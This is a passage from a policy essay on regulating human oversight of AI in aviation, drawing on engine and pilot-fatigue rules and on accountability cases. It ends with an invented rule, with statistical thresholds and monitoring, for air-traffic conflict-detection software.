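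Human oversight of AI lacks several of these conditions. A stopped engine is obvious, but it may take a panel of experts to decide whether a recommended diversion was a bad one. Engines of one type also stay similar for years, so their operating hours can be pooled. Suppose 200 aircraft each fly 1,500 hours before a developer replaces the software with a retrained version. Those 300,000 hours could demonstrate a failure rate of about one in 100,000 hours at best, and the count may have to start again for the new version.

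Unlike a second engine, a human backup loses practice and attention as the primary system becomes more reliable. The human may also rely on the same sensors as the AI, which makes the two less independent, just as a shared maintenance error does with two engines.

Some AI functions make thousands of decisions a day, so developers can collect evidence on them much faster than airlines collected evidence on engine shutdowns. They can also gather evidence from shadow operations before a system controls anything. Boeing got 180-minute approval for its 777 at entry into service in 1995 after extra testing, which shows that regulators will accept other evidence in place of a service record. But Boeing was building on decades of experience with similar engines.

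### Pilots' hours

Fatigue is closer to the problem of human oversight because it concerns how well a person performs. The FAA's Part 117, which has applied to passenger airlines since January 2014, keeps fixed limits. A two-pilot crew may fly for at most nine hours if it reports between 5 a.m. and 7.59 p.m., and eight hours otherwise. The maximum duty period ranges from 9 to 14 hours, depending on its start time and number of flights. Before duty, pilots need ten hours' rest, with the opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep.

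Section 117.7 lets an airline exceed these limits if the FAA approves a fatigue risk management system that provides at least an equivalent level of safety against fatigue-related accidents and incidents. The rule lists what the system must contain:

- a fatigue risk management policy
- education and awareness training
- a fatigue reporting system
- a way to monitor flight crew fatigue
- an incident reporting process
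- a performance evaluation.

ICAO's Annex 6 has a similar structure. Each country must set fixed limits, and may allow fatigue risk management systems as an alternative if it is satisfied that they are at least as safe. An airline can use such a system for some flights and the fixed limits for the rest. Airlines that use a system still need maximum duty times and minimum rest periods. The authority must tighten these if the airline's data shows they are too lenient, and may relax them only after evaluating the airline's justification.

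Researchers can measure fatigue more easily than accidents. Pilots can rate their own sleepiness, take a reaction test in which they press a button each time a signal appears, and wear wrist monitors that estimate their sleep. An airline can then compare crews on a proposed long flight with crews on a flight within the limits.

Measuring an outcome on a continuous scale, such as hours of sleep, also takes fewer people than counting failures. Suppose pilots' sleep typically varies by an hour either way, and a regulator would tolerate an average loss of 30 minutes. If the two flights really allowed equal sleep, testing about 50 pilots on each would give an 80% chance of showing that the loss was within the limit. The earlier comparison of failures in one-pilot and two-pilot crews needed about 1,500 runs with each type of crew.

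This approach is efficient, but it relies on sleep as a proxy for safety. The regulator has to trust the research linking lost sleep to mistakes, and the airline has to collect honest data. Pilots may not report fatigue if they expect to get in trouble for it. Conditions can also lapse when no one checks them for years, as happened with the FAA's Citation exemptions.

Regulators could apply the continuous measure to AI by recording how many seconds remained when a pilot recovered from a failure, not only whether the pilot recovered. A group that recovers with 20 seconds to spare has a larger safety margin than one that recovers with two, even if every pilot in both groups recovers. AI oversight still lacks a fixed starting point comparable to the nine-hour limit. For example, no rule limits how long a person may supervise a learned system without a break, so an applicant has no agreed baseline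 to match.

### Inspecting the results

An outcome rule also changes the inspector's work. Inspectors who have spent their careers checking equipment against a list must instead judge whether a company's methods work. Some participants in the Harvard workshop thought the change could take a generation.

The FAA has sponsored research on how to make it. For *Survey of Performance-Based and Risk-Based Oversight Strategies and Methods*, Gilbert, Lamont and Bell (2025) interviewed the agency's safety staff and reviewed more than 200 sources from aviation, nuclear power, oil and gas, public transport and other fields. They define performance-based oversight as assessing how well a company's management system achieves defined safety objectives. Under Coglianese's classification, much of this is oversight of management-based rules, despite the name.

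Gilbert and colleagues concluded that this kind of oversight should supplement compliance inspections, not replace them. They recommend trying changes in a limited area before extending them, and investing in a trained, confident workforce. They also recommend safety indicators with several thresholds, set early enough for the company, and then the regulator, to act before an accident. For example, one agency described at the Harvard workshop required a company with two consecutive "risky" ratings to propose corrections, and took progressively more control as the risk rose.

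Another recommendation is to measure how well each barrier against accidents works. For an AI system, the FAA could track how often the software makes a mistake, how often a monitor blocks it and how often a person catches it. The FAA would then see a fall in the human catch rate even if there were no accidents.

The interim version of the study, from August 2025, shows how much the FAA still has to learn. Gilbert and colleagues propose ten research topics, including clear, measurable safety objectives and lessons from performance-based rules that failed outside the FAA. They also suggest comparing airlines' safety before and after they adopted safety management systems, to check that the systems deliver the expected benefit, and stress-testing inspections to see whether inspectors notice lapses in a company's processes. Such a stress test would be useful before the FAA asks its inspectors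 to judge a company's claims about human oversight.

### Who answers for the human role?

A government that requires two pilots has chosen the human role and bears some political responsibility for it. Responsibility is easier to dispute when a company chooses the role and persuades the regulator that it is safe. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, says performance-based regulations transfer to airlines the duty to monitor safety and act on what they find. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found gaps in accountability in the regulation of buildings, fire safety, food and nuclear power, and warned that these gaps could give companies subtle influence over their regulators.

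In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person at the controls to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. When something goes wrong, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Air France aircraft lost over the Atlantic in 2009.

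A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her argument. Coglianese and Crum recount that a self-driving Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. The person paid to supervise the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She had a clear duty that she may have neglected, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a car that rarely needed help.

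Mosley quotes an official inquiry's finding that litigation in New Zealand placed most of the responsibility for leaking buildings on building inspectors, although many other parties had contributed to the leaks. Owners also generally had only ten years to sue, and some defects took longer to appear. Blame is not always concentrated this way in aviation. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted Skyguide employees other than the controller on duty.

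The party that pays compensation can also differ from the party that is blamed. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, up to a set amount, without proof of fault. The passenger's family doesn't have to establish whether a pilot, an airline manager or a neural network made the mistake. The pilot can still lose a licence or face prosecution over the same accident.

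A regulator could reduce the crumple-zone problem by making the company state exactly what it expects the person to do, how quickly, and what evidence shows that people can do it. If preventing an accident depended on a response that the company's own trials had shown to be unreliable, the company would be responsible for relying on it. Companies might respond by writing sweeping duties into their manuals, such as "monitor the system at all times", so the regulator would have to reject any duty that the company had not tested.

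Operators should keep some responsibility, since people who are never answerable may take less care. The fatigue rules are a better model because they give duties to both pilots and airlines. Under section 117.5, pilots must report for duty rested and declare that they are fit to fly, and the airline must not let a pilot fly if either the pilot or the airline believes the pilot is too tired. For AI, the operator could be responsible for paying attention, and the company for designing a task that people can pay attention to.

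### An illustration of a combined rule

The following rule and its numbers are invented. The rule covers software that detects when two aircraft in high-altitude airspace are going to come too close and chooses an instruction to keep them apart. In the earlier calculation, requiring a controller's approval was safer when the system detected the conflict early, but could take too long when it detected the conflict late. The rule therefore allows an alternative to approval only when the aircraft are within three minutes of losing separation.

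No evidence can change the requirements in the fixed minimum. Each sector must have a licensed controller who can switch the software off with one action, and traffic must stay low enough for that controller to manage without the software. A separate conventional program must block any instruction that would create another conflict, and the software must not learn in service. By default, the controller must also approve every instruction, unless the air traffic provider qualifies for the alternative.

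**The demonstrated alternative.** For late conflicts, the software may send its instruction after 20 seconds unless the controller cancels it. To qualify, the provider has to supply evidence of three kinds:

1. The software runs in the background on real traffic, without sending anything. It has to handle 3,000 late conflicts without a wrong instruction, or 4,750 with one. Either result shows with 95% confidence that it errs no more than about once in 1,000.
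2. Controllers work full-length simulator shifts in which some instructions are wrong, without knowing when. They have to cancel 29 out of 29 wrong instructions in time, or 45 out of 46, which shows with 95% confidence that they catch at least nine in ten.
3. The provider measures how often late conflicts lead to a loss of separation when controllers must approve each instruction. The alternative has to do at least as well.

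If the software and the controllers only just met the first two standards, a wrong instruction would get through in about one late conflict in 10,000. If approval currently came too late once in 50 conflicts, the alternative would be far safer. If it came too late only once in 20,000, the provider would have to keep the approval requirement. The comparison is reliable only if the planted errors resemble those the software makes, so the simulator trials should include the errors found in the background runs.

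**Monitoring.** Losses of separation are too rare to give much warning, so the provider counts wrong instructions, including those that the controller or the separate program stopped. An independent panel reviews the cancelled instructions and a random sample of all instructions, because otherwise a controller who cancelled nothing would make the software look perfect. The provider also repeats the planted-error trials every six months.

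Six wrong instructions in the latest 5,000 late conflicts lead to an investigation, and ten end the alternative. Software that normally errs once in 2,000 conflicts would reach six by chance in about 4% of such periods and ten in about 0.03%. If its error rate rose fourfold, it would reach six about 93% of the time and ten about 54%. A new software version, missing data or a failed set of planted-error trials also ends the alternative until the provider qualifies again.

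When the alternative ends, controllers go back to approving every instruction the same day. The regulator doesn't have to prove fault first, and the provider has to earn the permission again. The switch is possible because the fixed minimum keeps traffic manageable and controllers still approve instructions for early conflicts. If the provider had used the software to fit in more aircraft or employ fewer controllers, the regulator would have to cut traffic to withdraw permission, and would be under great pressure not to.

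The provider's chief executive would sign the application and be accountable for the choice of 20 seconds. A controller would be accountable for ignoring the screen, but not for missing an error that controllers in the trials had also missed. In the United States, the FAA would be both the provider and the regulator, so an outside body should hold the data and declare when a trigger has been reached.

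The count treats errors as independent, but the same software can make the same errors in every sector that uses it. The rule would therefore need another fixed limit, such as a requirement to introduce each new version in a few sectors first.
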